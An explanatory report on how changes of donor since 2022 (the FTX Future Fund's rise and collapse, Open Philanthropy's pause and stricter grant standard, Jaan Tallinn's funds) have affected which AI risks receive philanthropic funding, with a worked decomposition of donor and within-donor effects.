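# How changes of donor since 2022 have affected which AI risks get funded

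## Who pays for work on AI risk, and how to tell a change of donor from a change of mind

Work on AI risk is research, policy advocacy and training that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. AI companies and governments pay for some of it. Much of the rest, at nonprofits and in university groups, depends on philanthropy, and before 2022 one couple supplied most of that philanthropy in a typical year. Since then, the FTX Future Fund opened and collapsed within 2022, the couple's foundation left some areas in 2024, and people and foundations with shares in the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give. The mix of AI risks that philanthropists pay to reduce has also shifted. The new donors did not necessarily cause that shift, because existing donors also change their minds, and sometimes no longer have the time or patience to continue.

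### The donors before 2022

The field began very small. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), groups that worked explicitly on existential risk from superintelligent machines spent $1.75 million in 2014. Two institutes spent almost all of it, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. Part of the growth came from grants by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015.

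80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time, gave about $40 million to work on AI risk in 2019. That was about a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. The author called the numbers extremely rough. Most of the $416 million consists of grants listed in the database of one organisation, Open Philanthropy. The author guessed that all other donors to long-term causes and to the movement itself gave a combined $30 million a year, only part of which went to AI.

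Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It began making AI safety grants in 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

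Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was the other steady donor. He reported $22 million of grants across all causes for 2021 in *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview*. Much of his money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also distributed money from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, in a grant round in late 2021. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* put that round at $8 million to $12 million.

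The field also received windfalls in 2021. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, lists two gifts to MIRI that year: $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency holder. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in the same year, about twice the $336 million that the post attributes to all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017. The post's chart of yearly funding omits this gift. A chart that included it would show 2021 as the year the field's main donor changed, although little of the money had reached any researcher by then.

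### Donors and grantmakers

Here, a donor is the person, foundation or company that owns the money and has the final say over how it is spent. A grantmaker finds and recommends grants, often with a donor's money. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy illustrate the difference. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* explained that Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. Tuna and Moskovitz covered Open Philanthropy's running costs and sat on both of its boards, which Tuna chaired. Staff chose most of the grants, but the couple could decline any of them.

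Tallinn delegates more formally. In the round described in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant. Tallinn entered how much he wanted to defer to each evaluator, and could adjust the final sums. Evaluators in the round's "Freedom Track" recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, while those in the "Main Track" recommended $46,000. For SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the Main Track recommended $754,000 and the Freedom Track nothing. Some of the gap may arise because money from one track makes money from another less necessary. Still, a donor's spending can change because he has asked different evaluators.

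Money often passes through more than one grantmaker. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $675,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*). About half its money has come from Open Philanthropy. A table that lists each of these grantmakers separately can therefore count some dollars twice. To avoid this, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from 2026, warns that some money may appear in more than one of its rows.

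A table of grantmakers also doesn't show when the donors change. Open Philanthropy directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, across all its causes, and more than twice that in 2025. If its grants shift towards one risk, the reason may be a new donor, while Tuna and Moskovitz spend as before. We need to sort grants by donor to see whether a change of donor affects which risks get funded.

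### Kinds of risk and kinds of work

The risk mix is the share of AI-risk funding that goes to each kind of risk. Misalignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend and escapes their control. Misuse risk is the danger that people use AI to do harm, for instance through cyber attacks or biological weapons. Societal harms come from the ordinary spread of AI, and include lost jobs, weakened democracy and harm to children. Digital minds work is research on whether AI systems could themselves have interests that matter morally.

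Grant records seldom divide money by risk. The Centre for Effective Altruism sorted its early figures by activity, such as technical research, strategy and outreach, and a strategy group may study both misuse and misalignment. In its review of 2019, Open Philanthropy listed MIRI, the research organisation Ought and a fellowship for young AI researchers under the single heading of potential risks from advanced AI. The fellowship trains people, and its effect on the mix of risks studied depends on what the fellows later choose to work on. Nearly every grant in Tallinn's 2025 round is for "general support". The Technology and Security Policy Center at RAND, an American think tank, was recommended for about $1 million of this support, and the entry does not assign the money to a particular risk.

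Funding can appear to shift from one risk to another when only the kind of work has changed. For example, if a donor moves $10 million from laboratory research on misalignment to lobbying for laws that would slow the most dangerous systems, the money may well still address the same risk.

Funding totals also depend on what counts as AI risk. 80,000 Hours listed biosecurity separately from AI, at $41 million for 2019, so its AI total leaves out any of that money spent guarding against AI-assisted biological weapons. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* deliberately excludes work on the labour market, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Its figures for societal harms are therefore close to zero by definition, and they would not include a new donor who funded only that work.

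### Three explanations for a changed mix

The share of money going to misalignment can fall even if no existing donor changes their mind, because people with other interests may now supply more of the total. A donor's share of the total can also grow without any new decision. Jaan Tallinn, for example, pledged to give, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least the value of 20,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether at that year's lowest price. Because the price rose, this minimum went from $14.4 million for 2021 to $42 million for 2024, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*.

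Alternatively, an argument or event may have persuaded the same donors that another risk is larger, or that money can do more about it. Reasoning published before the grants is good evidence of this, as is a similar shift at about the same time by donors who do not share advisers.

A donor may also stop funding work without changing its mind, because it has reached a limit. Overseeing grants takes time, controversial grantees damage its reputation, and some policy work makes political enemies. A donor in this position may drop work that its own grantmaker still recommends, or say it hopes someone else will fund it. Much of the dispute over Good Ventures' withdrawal from some areas in 2024 concerns whether the foundation had reached such a limit or had never found the work convincing. The two are hard to separate even in principle, since a donor will put up with more criticism for work it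 firmly believes in.

Some changes of donor might also reasonably be called delayed effects of persuasion. Some people join an AI company because they fear AI and want careful people to build it, and the company's success makes them rich. When they start to give, an argument that persuaded them years earlier is part of why they have the money and how they use it. Tallinn is an early case of the overlap between safety donors and AI investors. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to the copy of his Wikipedia entry at Longterm Wiki.

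### Splitting the change in two

Economists have a method for a similar problem. When an industry becomes more productive, they ask whether its firms improved or whether the better firms grew. Put donors in the place of firms. Let w be a donor's share of all the money, and m the part of that donor's money that goes to risk r. Then:

share of risk r = sum over donors of (w × m)

change in that share = sum of (change in w × average m) + sum of (average w × change in m)

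Each average is the mean of the "before" and "after" values. The first sum is the donor effect, the part of the change that comes from some donors giving a larger or smaller share of the total. The second is the within-donor change, the part that comes from donors changing their own spending. The formula is a simple form of one that Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev published in 1995, which *Frontier Firms, Inefficiency and Productivity Dynamics* reproduces.

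Here is an invented case with two donors and misalignment as the risk.

| | Share of all money (w), before → after | Part spent on misalignment (m), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 80% → 50% | 60% → 50% |
| Donor B | 20% → 50% | 20% → 20% |

In this example, donor A's share of all funding falls from 80% to 50%, and the part of its money that goes to misalignment falls from 60% to 50%. Donor B's share of all funding rises from 20% to 50%, and it gives 20% of its money to misalignment throughout. Misalignment's share of all funding therefore falls from 52% (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) to 35% (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20), a drop of 17 points. The change in donors accounts for 10.5 of those points. A's smaller share of funding removes 16.5 points (0.3 × 55, where 55 is the average of A's two misalignment percentages), and B's larger share adds 6 (0.3 × 20). The change within donors accounts for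 the other 6.5 points, which is A's 10-point cut to misalignment multiplied by its average share of funding, 0.65.

The formula uses averages because the order of events affects the answer. If the money changes hands first and A changes its spending afterwards, the change of hands accounts for a drop of 12 points and the change in spending for 5. If A changes its spending first, that accounts for 8 points and the change of hands for 9. The formula takes the midpoint of the two figures for each step.

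It would also be odd to read B's 6 points as B raising the misalignment share. Measuring each donor's m against the average overall share for the two years, here 43.5%, avoids this. A's decline then accounts for 3.45 points of the fall and B's growth for 7.05. The total is still 10.5 because the weights always add up to one.

A donor that enters between the two years has no earlier spending to compare, so its whole contribution counts toward the donor effect. That contribution is its new weight times its m minus the average overall share. For a donor that leaves, the same product is calculated with its old weight and old m, then subtracted. One drawback is that comparing 2021 with 2023 would give the FTX Future Fund no weight, because it opened and closed in between.

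These conventions affect results. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan observe that, in studies of firms, the measured contribution of reallocation varies over time and between sectors and is sensitive to the method. Marc Melitz and Sašo Polanec argue in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit* that the usual formulas bias the contributions of firms that enter and leave. Their method compares newcomers with the continuing firms alone. Suppose donor A initially supplies all the money. It then cuts misalignment from 60% to 50% of its spending, and a newcomer arrives that supplies 20% of the new total and spends 20% of its own money on misalignment. The overall share falls from 60% to 44%. The formula with averages assigns 7 of the 16 points to the newcomer's arrival and 9 to A's change of spending, while Melitz and Polanec's method assigns 6 and 10. The difference between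 the methods increases with the newcomer's share of funding, which matters in a field where one gift can exceed the previous decade's total.

Even an exact figure for the within-donor change would not show that an argument caused it. In the invented example, A's spending on misalignment fell from 60% to 50% of its budget. A may have read something convincing, or its trustees may have tired of bad press. A may also have stepped back because B was now paying the same grantees, in which case the formula counts an effect of the change of donor as a within-donor change. The timing of grants can also produce such a change. Open Philanthropy made a grant of about $11 million in 2021 to cover five years at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, and a donor that does this can appear to spend heavily in one year and little in the next. 80,000 Hours averaged three years of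 grants to reduce this effect. The donor effect can also reflect an argument, since one that persuades B to give more, without altering what B gives to, raises B's weight but leaves its m unchanged.

A risk's share of funding can also fall while the amount spent on it rises. If the total in the invented case doubles from $100 million to $200 million, spending on misalignment rises from $52 million to $70 million, although its share drops by 17 points. Donor A spends slightly more on misalignment than before, $50 million instead of $48 million, and no grantee has to lose money.

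## 2022: what the FTX Future Fund paid for, and its collapse

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as one of the philanthropic arms of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded in 2019. Its staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year. According to the launch text, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. That maximum was more than twice what donors in effective altruism had given to all causes in 2019.

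The fund's stated purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risk, economic growth, relations between great powers and the governance of space. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier worked on grants at Open Philanthropy, led the small team that made grants with money from Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX. By the autumn the team's other members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to start the effective altruism movement.

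When the Future Fund (2022) announced itself online, a reader asked what it would add, since Open Philanthropy seemed to have more money for these areas than projects to spend it on. Beckstead replied that the fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's and that the two had very similar views of the world. The differences he mentioned were in method. One would therefore expect this second large donor to increase the amount of money more than it changed the mix of risks funded.

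### Where the money went

In less than four months, up to mid-June 2022, the Future Fund made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022), roughly a third of all effective altruism funding in 2019. Of this, $20 million went to AI. Later accounts put its AI safety funding at $30 million or more, and grants made after June may explain the difference.

The fund's staff found some projects themselves, and anyone could apply for money through an open call. The fund also gave chosen outsiders budgets to make grants of their own, an arrangement called regranting.

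| Channel | All grants | AI | Biosecurity | Effective altruism | AI's share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led | $73M (25 grants) | $5M (1) | $18M (3) | $24M (10) | 7% |
| Open call | $27M (69) | $5M (15) | $12M (16) | $3M (10) | 19% |
| Regranting | $31M (168) | $11M (60) | $1M (11) | $7M (41) | 35% |
| Total | $132M (262) | $20M (76) | $30M (30) | $34M (61) | 15% |

The columns don't add up exactly because the fund rounded its figures. Smaller categories, such as economic growth and forecasting, account for the rest.

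AI received more grants than any other area, but biosecurity received about 50% more money than AI. The largest category was effective altruism, which included about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism to run conferences and support student groups. Another $10 million went to finding and training talented people. Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker, received $15 million to pass on to research on global priorities, nuclear weapons policy and other long-term causes. These three items make up about 45% of the total, and none was for a particular risk.

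The two largest AI grants were $5 million each. One went to Ought, a research organisation, for Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Ought hoped to learn how people could supervise an AI system by checking the steps of its reasoning instead of only its final answer. The other was the only staff-led grant in the table, and the fund did not name its recipient in the June update. Cornell University received $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems honest and controllable, received $1.25 million. The Federation of American Scientists received $1 million for three years of work on AI policy and the immigration of skilled workers. Anca Dragan's group at Berkeley received $800,000 to study how AI systems can learn human values.

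The fund's public list of grants as of late July is incomplete, but it gives a rough breakdown by type of AI risk. It totals about $91 million, and about 30 entries, worth about $13 million, are mainly about AI. Most of these were for work on misalignment, or for courses, prizes and student research in the subject. A Cambridge researcher received $380,000 to train language models to spot flaws in other models' arguments, and to test whether this helps non-experts judge those arguments. Another grant funded a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Apart from the $1 million above, the AI policy grants are few and small. The list includes no grants on jobs or digital minds.

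Grants relevant to AI misuse are harder to classify. SecureBio received $1.2 million for work that included screening orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. Screening would also help against someone who had used an AI system to design a pathogen, but the fund counted the grant as biosecurity. If only grants in the fund's AI category count as AI risk funding, it paid almost entirely for work on misalignment.

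### How the methods shaped the mix

Regrantors put five times as large a share of their funding into AI as staff did, partly because the two groups looked for projects in different places.

The open call ran for three weeks from 28 February and drew over 1,700 applications, of which the fund accepted 4%. Beckstead's team had hoped that technology founders from outside effective altruism would propose new organisations, but most of the applications they liked came from people who already worked in the fund's areas or belonged to the movement. In biosecurity, however, the call turned up projects on protective equipment and surface sterilisation that the staff might not otherwise have considered. In AI alignment, they singled out only Levine's application. Few outsiders were ready to start work on alignment in early 2022, whereas a materials scientist could work on protective masks without first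 learning a new field.

Regranting worked through personal networks. The Future Fund (2022) had invited 21 regrantors when it announced the programme and had over 100 by April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff screened each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. In one case, a regrantor noticed a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention, and the fund approved a grant within 24 hours, before the student had to answer a law firm's job offer.

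This speed suited individuals. Of the 168 regrants, 110 were under $50,000 and together came to only $2 million. Over 20 of these, at $3,000 to $20,000 each, went to university students for summer research, mostly in AI safety. One researcher received $37,500 for three months of work and another $42,600 for four. So AI's large share of the regrants by number went mainly to people at the start of their careers, but the single grant to Ought made up almost half of AI's $11 million.

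Regranting apparently did little to bring in other people's views of which risks matter. The Future Fund reported that its staff had not known of most of the opportunities that regrantors found, but it estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor.

The choice of channel still affected how much money went to AI. The fund had set aside over $100 million for regrantors, who had spent $31 million of it. If they had spent the rest in the same proportions, AI's share of the fund's money would have risen from 15% to about 22%, or to about 18% if the Ought grant was a one-off. That would have counted as a within-donor change. It would have come from a decision about how to find projects, without anyone changing their estimate of the danger.

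### A prize for changing the fund's mind

On 23 September the fund offered to pay people who could persuade it to change its position on AI. Beckstead wrote in the announcement that he strongly suspected the fund was wrong in at least one of three ways: the concern with AI was a misguided sideshow, AI deserved even more attention, or the fund was looking at the wrong aspects of the problem. He wrote that the answer would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

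The largest prizes depended on three probabilities. Beckstead defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that changes the economy as much as systems able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would.

| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to |
|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its potential because it loses control of AI | 15% | 7% or 35% |
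| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% |

The prize rose to $1.5 million for a shift below 3% or above 75% on either of the first two claims. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and $200,000 for a standard critique of its view. The three most useful entries would receive at least $50,000 each, and the next three to ten entries would receive $15,000 each.

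Multiplying 60% by 15% gives a roughly 9% chance that humans lose control of AI this century with catastrophic results, if the 15% also holds for AGI that arrives after 2070. An entry that moved the 15% to 7% would have lowered this to about 4%, and one that moved it to 35% would have raised it to 21%. A donor that scales spending to the size of the risk would halve its AI budget in the first case and more than double it in the second.

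Beckstead anticipated the worry that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on a cause would not admit to a mistake. A panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting short-term events, would therefore review some of the entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly denied an entrant one of the large prizes, that entrant would receive at least $200,000.

The contest had two weaknesses as a test of whether arguments change funding. First, the probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he noted that they did not necessarily represent the views of his team or the fund's donors. A winning essay would have persuaded him, but the donors might still have disagreed. Second, the announcement named two dangers, loss of control and the concentration of power in whoever leads in AI, but the large prizes covered only loss of control and the date of AGI. An essay arguing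 that money should move from misalignment to misuse could win a smaller prize for informing the fund's general outlook, but the table had no probability that reflected its argument. The contest could more easily have changed how much the fund spent on AI than which AI risks it funded.

People wrote essays for the contest, and the AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" and an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI will change the world without taking it over. The fund's team resigned six weeks before the deadline, and Beckstead later added a note, in a personal capacity, that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy (2023) called its own contest the next year the "spiritual successor" to this one. It offered $225,000 in total, a little more than the Future Fund's guaranteed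 minimum of $195,000 and far less than the fund's top prize.

### November 2022

FTX failed in November, when customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and the company could not pay them. It had let Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, use their money. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

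In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had funded the Future Fund. They expected the fund to be unable to honor "many committed grants".

It is unclear how many grants the fund paid, or how much they were worth. Its published totals count awards, which may be well above what it paid. Fortune (2022) put the awards at $160 million by 1 September. For the same date, ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a report on a cryptocurrency news site, gives over $160 million from staff and over $50 million from regrantors, so Fortune's figure probably leaves out the regrants. If so, the fund awarded nearly $80 million between mid-June and September, and the June breakdown by area covers none of it.

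Grants paid in instalments were the most at risk. Building a Stronger Future, another Bankman-Fried foundation, had awarded the investigative newsroom ProPublica a multi-year grant for reporting on pandemic preparedness and biosecurity. ProPublica's leaders told staff that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold, according to Fortune. They intended to continue the work with other money, which few of the Future Fund's individual grantees had. Open Philanthropy later offered emergency help to some of those grantees.

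Some grantees had chosen FTX over other funders. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong, received $2 million. In the comments beneath the resignation letter, one of its leaders explained why they had taken the grant despite hearing from many people that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. Taking FTX's money left Open Philanthropy and other donors with more to spend elsewhere, and it seemed to come with more freedom. The same person had advised against borrowing from FTX to buy property, because a loan would have tied the borrower to FTX for years. If many grantees reasoned like this, the Future Fund paid for some work in 2022 that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported, and those grantees had reason to go back to Open Philanthropy after November.

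### The fear of repayment

Grantees who had already received their money could be asked to return it, even if they had spent it on expenses such as rent. When a company goes bankrupt in the United States, its estate (the company's remaining assets, which lawyers gather for the creditors) can try to recover payments from the two years before the filing if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received too little in return. A supplier who acted in good faith can usually keep what it was paid for its goods, but good faith protects a charity much less because it has typically given the donor nothing of comparable value. The Future Fund was under nine months old when FTX filed, so all its grants fell within the two years.

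The largest repayment came from Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. In December 2023 it agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Evidence about the AI grantees is thinner. Longterm Wiki's *EA Institutions' Response to the FTX Collapse* reports that the Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned its $1.25 million, reasoning that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It also reports that the estate looked into $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, between May and September 2022. The wiki's own source check marks both claims as unsupported by the reference it examined, so they should be treated with some caution. If both are right, the two sums together come to more than a third of the $20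 million the fund had awarded for AI by June.

### The shares in Anthropic

FTX's largest outlay connected with AI safety was an investment of about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over concerns about safety. The investment was 25 times what the Future Fund had granted for AI by June. It was not philanthropy, because FTX received shares in return. Whether it counts as spending on AI risk depends on whether another careful AI company makes the world safer, and the people who worry most about AI disagree about that.

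Anthropic kept the money, and the shares passed to the bankruptcy estate. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of them for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment fund. The estate sold the rest within a few months, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion. The proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers, whose deposits the company had misused, and its other creditors.

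FTX's Anthropic shares sold for about ten times everything the Future Fund had awarded by June 2022. If FTX had been solvent and Bankman-Fried had given the proceeds to the fund, they could have paid for several years of grants. No AI safety group received any of the proceeds. Anthropic shares did eventually fund philanthropy, but through the company's founders and staff.

### What the field lost

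Biosecurity lost more money than AI, since it had $30 million of the June total and AI had $20 million. But much of the biosecurity money was invested in companies, including $10 million in HelixNano to test a Covid-19 vaccine against many variants and $3.6 million in AVECRIS to develop a genetic vaccine platform. Companies like these can look for other investors, while a student on a summer grant for alignment research has far fewer other sources of funding. AI also had more than twice as many grants as biosecurity.

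The money that people had expected was probably the greater loss. If the fund had spent its full $1 billion in a year at the June proportions, AI would have received about $150 million and biosecurity about $230 million, each several times what the area received in 2019. People had planned around sums of this size, and after November those plans had no donor.

None of this happened because anyone had changed their mind about AI. Nobody had refuted Beckstead's 15% estimate, and the resignation letter was about the honesty of the business and did not suggest that AI or pandemics now mattered less. The collapse did change some people's minds about other things. Commenters on the letter argued over whether a habit of taking huge gambles for good ends had contributed to the disaster, and whether effective altruists should trust their own judgement less. These arguments are about whom to take money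 from and how to reason about risk. They give no reason to think that AI systems are easier to control, though they could make a surviving donor more careful about its reputation.

The fund's arrival and departure may have had little effect on how money was divided among AI risks. If Beckstead was right that his views and Open Philanthropy's were nearly the same, the fund's mix was close to the average, so it would have changed the overall mix little even if it had supplied a very large share of the money. The fund differed more from other donors in how it split money between AI and biosecurity. Of the money it gave to the two areas, 40% went to AI, compared with 49% among the donors that 80,000 Hours counted for 2019. If the other donors still divided their money in roughly the 2019 proportions, the fund's collapse slightly raised AI's share relative to biosecurity, while leaving less money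 for both.

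## November 2022 to 2023: one large donor remains as ChatGPT changes the debate

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but within days of the collapse in November 2022 it paused most new commitments to "longtermist" work, meaning work intended to improve the far future. The pause covered AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder and then co-chief executive, announced the pause and hoped to end it in about a month. Staff would still honour existing commitments and make some grants, mostly urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet any future standard.

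Open Philanthropy paused its giving just as FTX's funding disappeared. Karnofsky reasoned that it would now have to consider many projects that FTX would have funded, so it could accept only a smaller fraction of what it saw. Its own capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen, while the field and its spending kept growing. One reader replied that Open Philanthropy should instead raise its longtermist spending sharply for a year. Another answered that FTX's support didn't prove a project was good, and suggested three-month exit grants for projects that missed the new standard.

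Open Philanthropy also invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply if the fund had not paid them, or if they wanted to set its money aside to return to FTX's creditors or depositors. It promised to judge them by the same standard as everyone else, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. One reader had proposed that Open Philanthropy insure grantees against demands for repayment, but it did not offer to do so. Another reader pointed out that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely, since the other side knows that somebody can pay.

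The total that Open Philanthropy gave these applicants is hard to establish. Its grant records include one entry of $753,162 for individual grantees' career-transition plans and list grants to organisations separately.

### A higher standard for every grant

Open Philanthropy's pause ended around the turn of the year. Karnofsky's January 2023 post, *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, describes what replaced it.

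Team leaders first ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months (about 142, by one reader's count), along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. If Open Philanthropy could make only one of two grants, the one it would choose ranked higher. The leaders sometimes ranked parts of a grant separately, because a project's first million dollars may do much more good than its second.

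Karnofsky then estimated an annual budget that would use up the longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, each $1 billion of starting capital would last 20 years at about $80 million of spending a year, or 50 years at about $55 million. He assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money, compared with about 30% until then.

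Finally, he divided the ranked list into tiers and looked at the cost of funding everything down to each one. Grantmakers would fund anything as good as a tier 4 grant. They would fund tier 5 only in certain cases, such as when the grant took little time to investigate.

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have passed, which means nearly half the money had gone to grants that Open Philanthropy would no longer make. He stressed that this did not make them bad grants. An organisation could therefore lose its funding because of the FTX collapse even if FTX had never funded it. Under the formula introduced earlier, this is a within-donor change, though another donor's exit helped cause it.

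Karnofsky expected longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years despite the higher standard, because so many good projects now lacked a donor. Alexander Berger, the other chief executive, later said he also wanted a strict standard to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some spending in the FTX era.

### What passed

Nobody outside Open Philanthropy can say with confidence which AI work fell below the line. Karnofsky defined the standard by comparison with specific past grants, which his grantmakers knew and applicants did not, and he didn't publish the ranking. A reader who worked at an incubator for new charities asked him to release it, so that founders would know what to propose and other donors could fill the gaps. Another replied that people would treat the tiers as ratings of whole organisations, although staff had judged only particular grants. Readers associated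 with Rethink Priorities, a research group, and Lightcone Infrastructure said Open Philanthropy could publish their tiers. Karnofsky said he expected to end funding for more projects than usual.

The grants that Open Philanthropy went on to make give some indication of what passed. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, in its January 2024 edition, lists five from 2023:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
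|---|---|---|
| Epoch | $6.9M | Research on trends in AI |
| Center for AI Safety | $4.0M | General support |
| EleutherAI | $2.6M | Interpretability, the study of how a model works internally |
| FAR AI | $460,000 | General support |
| Conjecture, for SERI MATS | $245,000 | Training for new alignment researchers |

These come to about $14 million of the $46 million that the *Overview* attributes to Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year. In December 2022, when the pause was ending or still in force, Open Philanthropy also recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people can predict events such as an AI catastrophe. It gave $5 million towards a $20 million safety research programme at the US National Science Foundation.

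Open Philanthropy had also paid for technical research, training and general support before the collapse, so these grants are little evidence that its stricter standard changed which AI risks it addressed. There are too few of them to rule out a change. The new standard could also have removed the weakest grants in every category without changing the mix.

### More grantmakers, two main donors

By the *Overview*'s figures, three funds supplied about $80 million for AI safety in 2023.

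| Fund | AI safety spending, 2023 | Share of the three | Median AI safety grant, all years | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46M | 57% | $257,000 | Good Ventures |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30M | 37% | $100,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3M | 5% | $25,000 | Individual donors and Open Philanthropy |

Good Ventures was the largest donor, but Tallinn's fund spent about two-thirds as much on AI safety as Open Philanthropy did. More than half of the $53 million that Tallinn's fund had given to the field since 2019 went out in 2023. In July of that year Tallinn updated his published priorities, apparently in favour of work on AI governance, so one of the two main donors was changing its spending as the debate changed.

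Almost all the remaining money also depended on these two donors. Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $3.1 million in 2023, and the fund granted $6.67 million across all its causes. If Open Philanthropy's money paid for a proportionate share of the fund's AI grants, the fund's other donors supplied only $2 million to $3 million of the $80 million.

New grantmakers appeared in 2023 but did not necessarily bring new donors, so an applicant who approached several organisations would often be asking the same donor for money. The LessWrong team at Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants, which aimed to give away $5 million in its first round. About 600 people and groups applied. Tallinn was Lightspeed's main donor, and the *Overview* includes its grants in the total for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

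Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund decided to become more independent of each other. Open Philanthropy replaced its direct grants to the fund with an offer to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million. In September 2023 one of the fund's managers estimated that it would be $450,000 a month short over the following six months. The fund's typical grant was about a tenth the size of Open Philanthropy's, so a shortfall mostly affected individuals and very small projects. Students and independent researchers had already lost funding from the Future Fund's regrantors.

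That summer John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, wrote that grantmakers in his field used to lack good projects and now lacked money. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, had money but too few staff to give it away, which was part of the reason applicants elsewhere ran out of money. In September Ajeya Cotra, then its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, wrote that all its AI teams were understaffed and could not evaluate every plausible grant.

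AI safety also received money from outside the three funds. The *Overview* estimates, very roughly, that AI companies spent $32 million a year on their own safety teams. Including this lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 41%. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Late in the year, an industry group and OpenAI each announced $10 million for outside research. Academic and independent researchers still relied mainly on the philanthropic funds, because companies spend their safety budgets mostly on their own employees.

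### ChatGPT as a rival explanation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. Donors had just lost a large partner when they saw this striking demonstration of AI, so any change in their spending in 2023 could come from either event or both.

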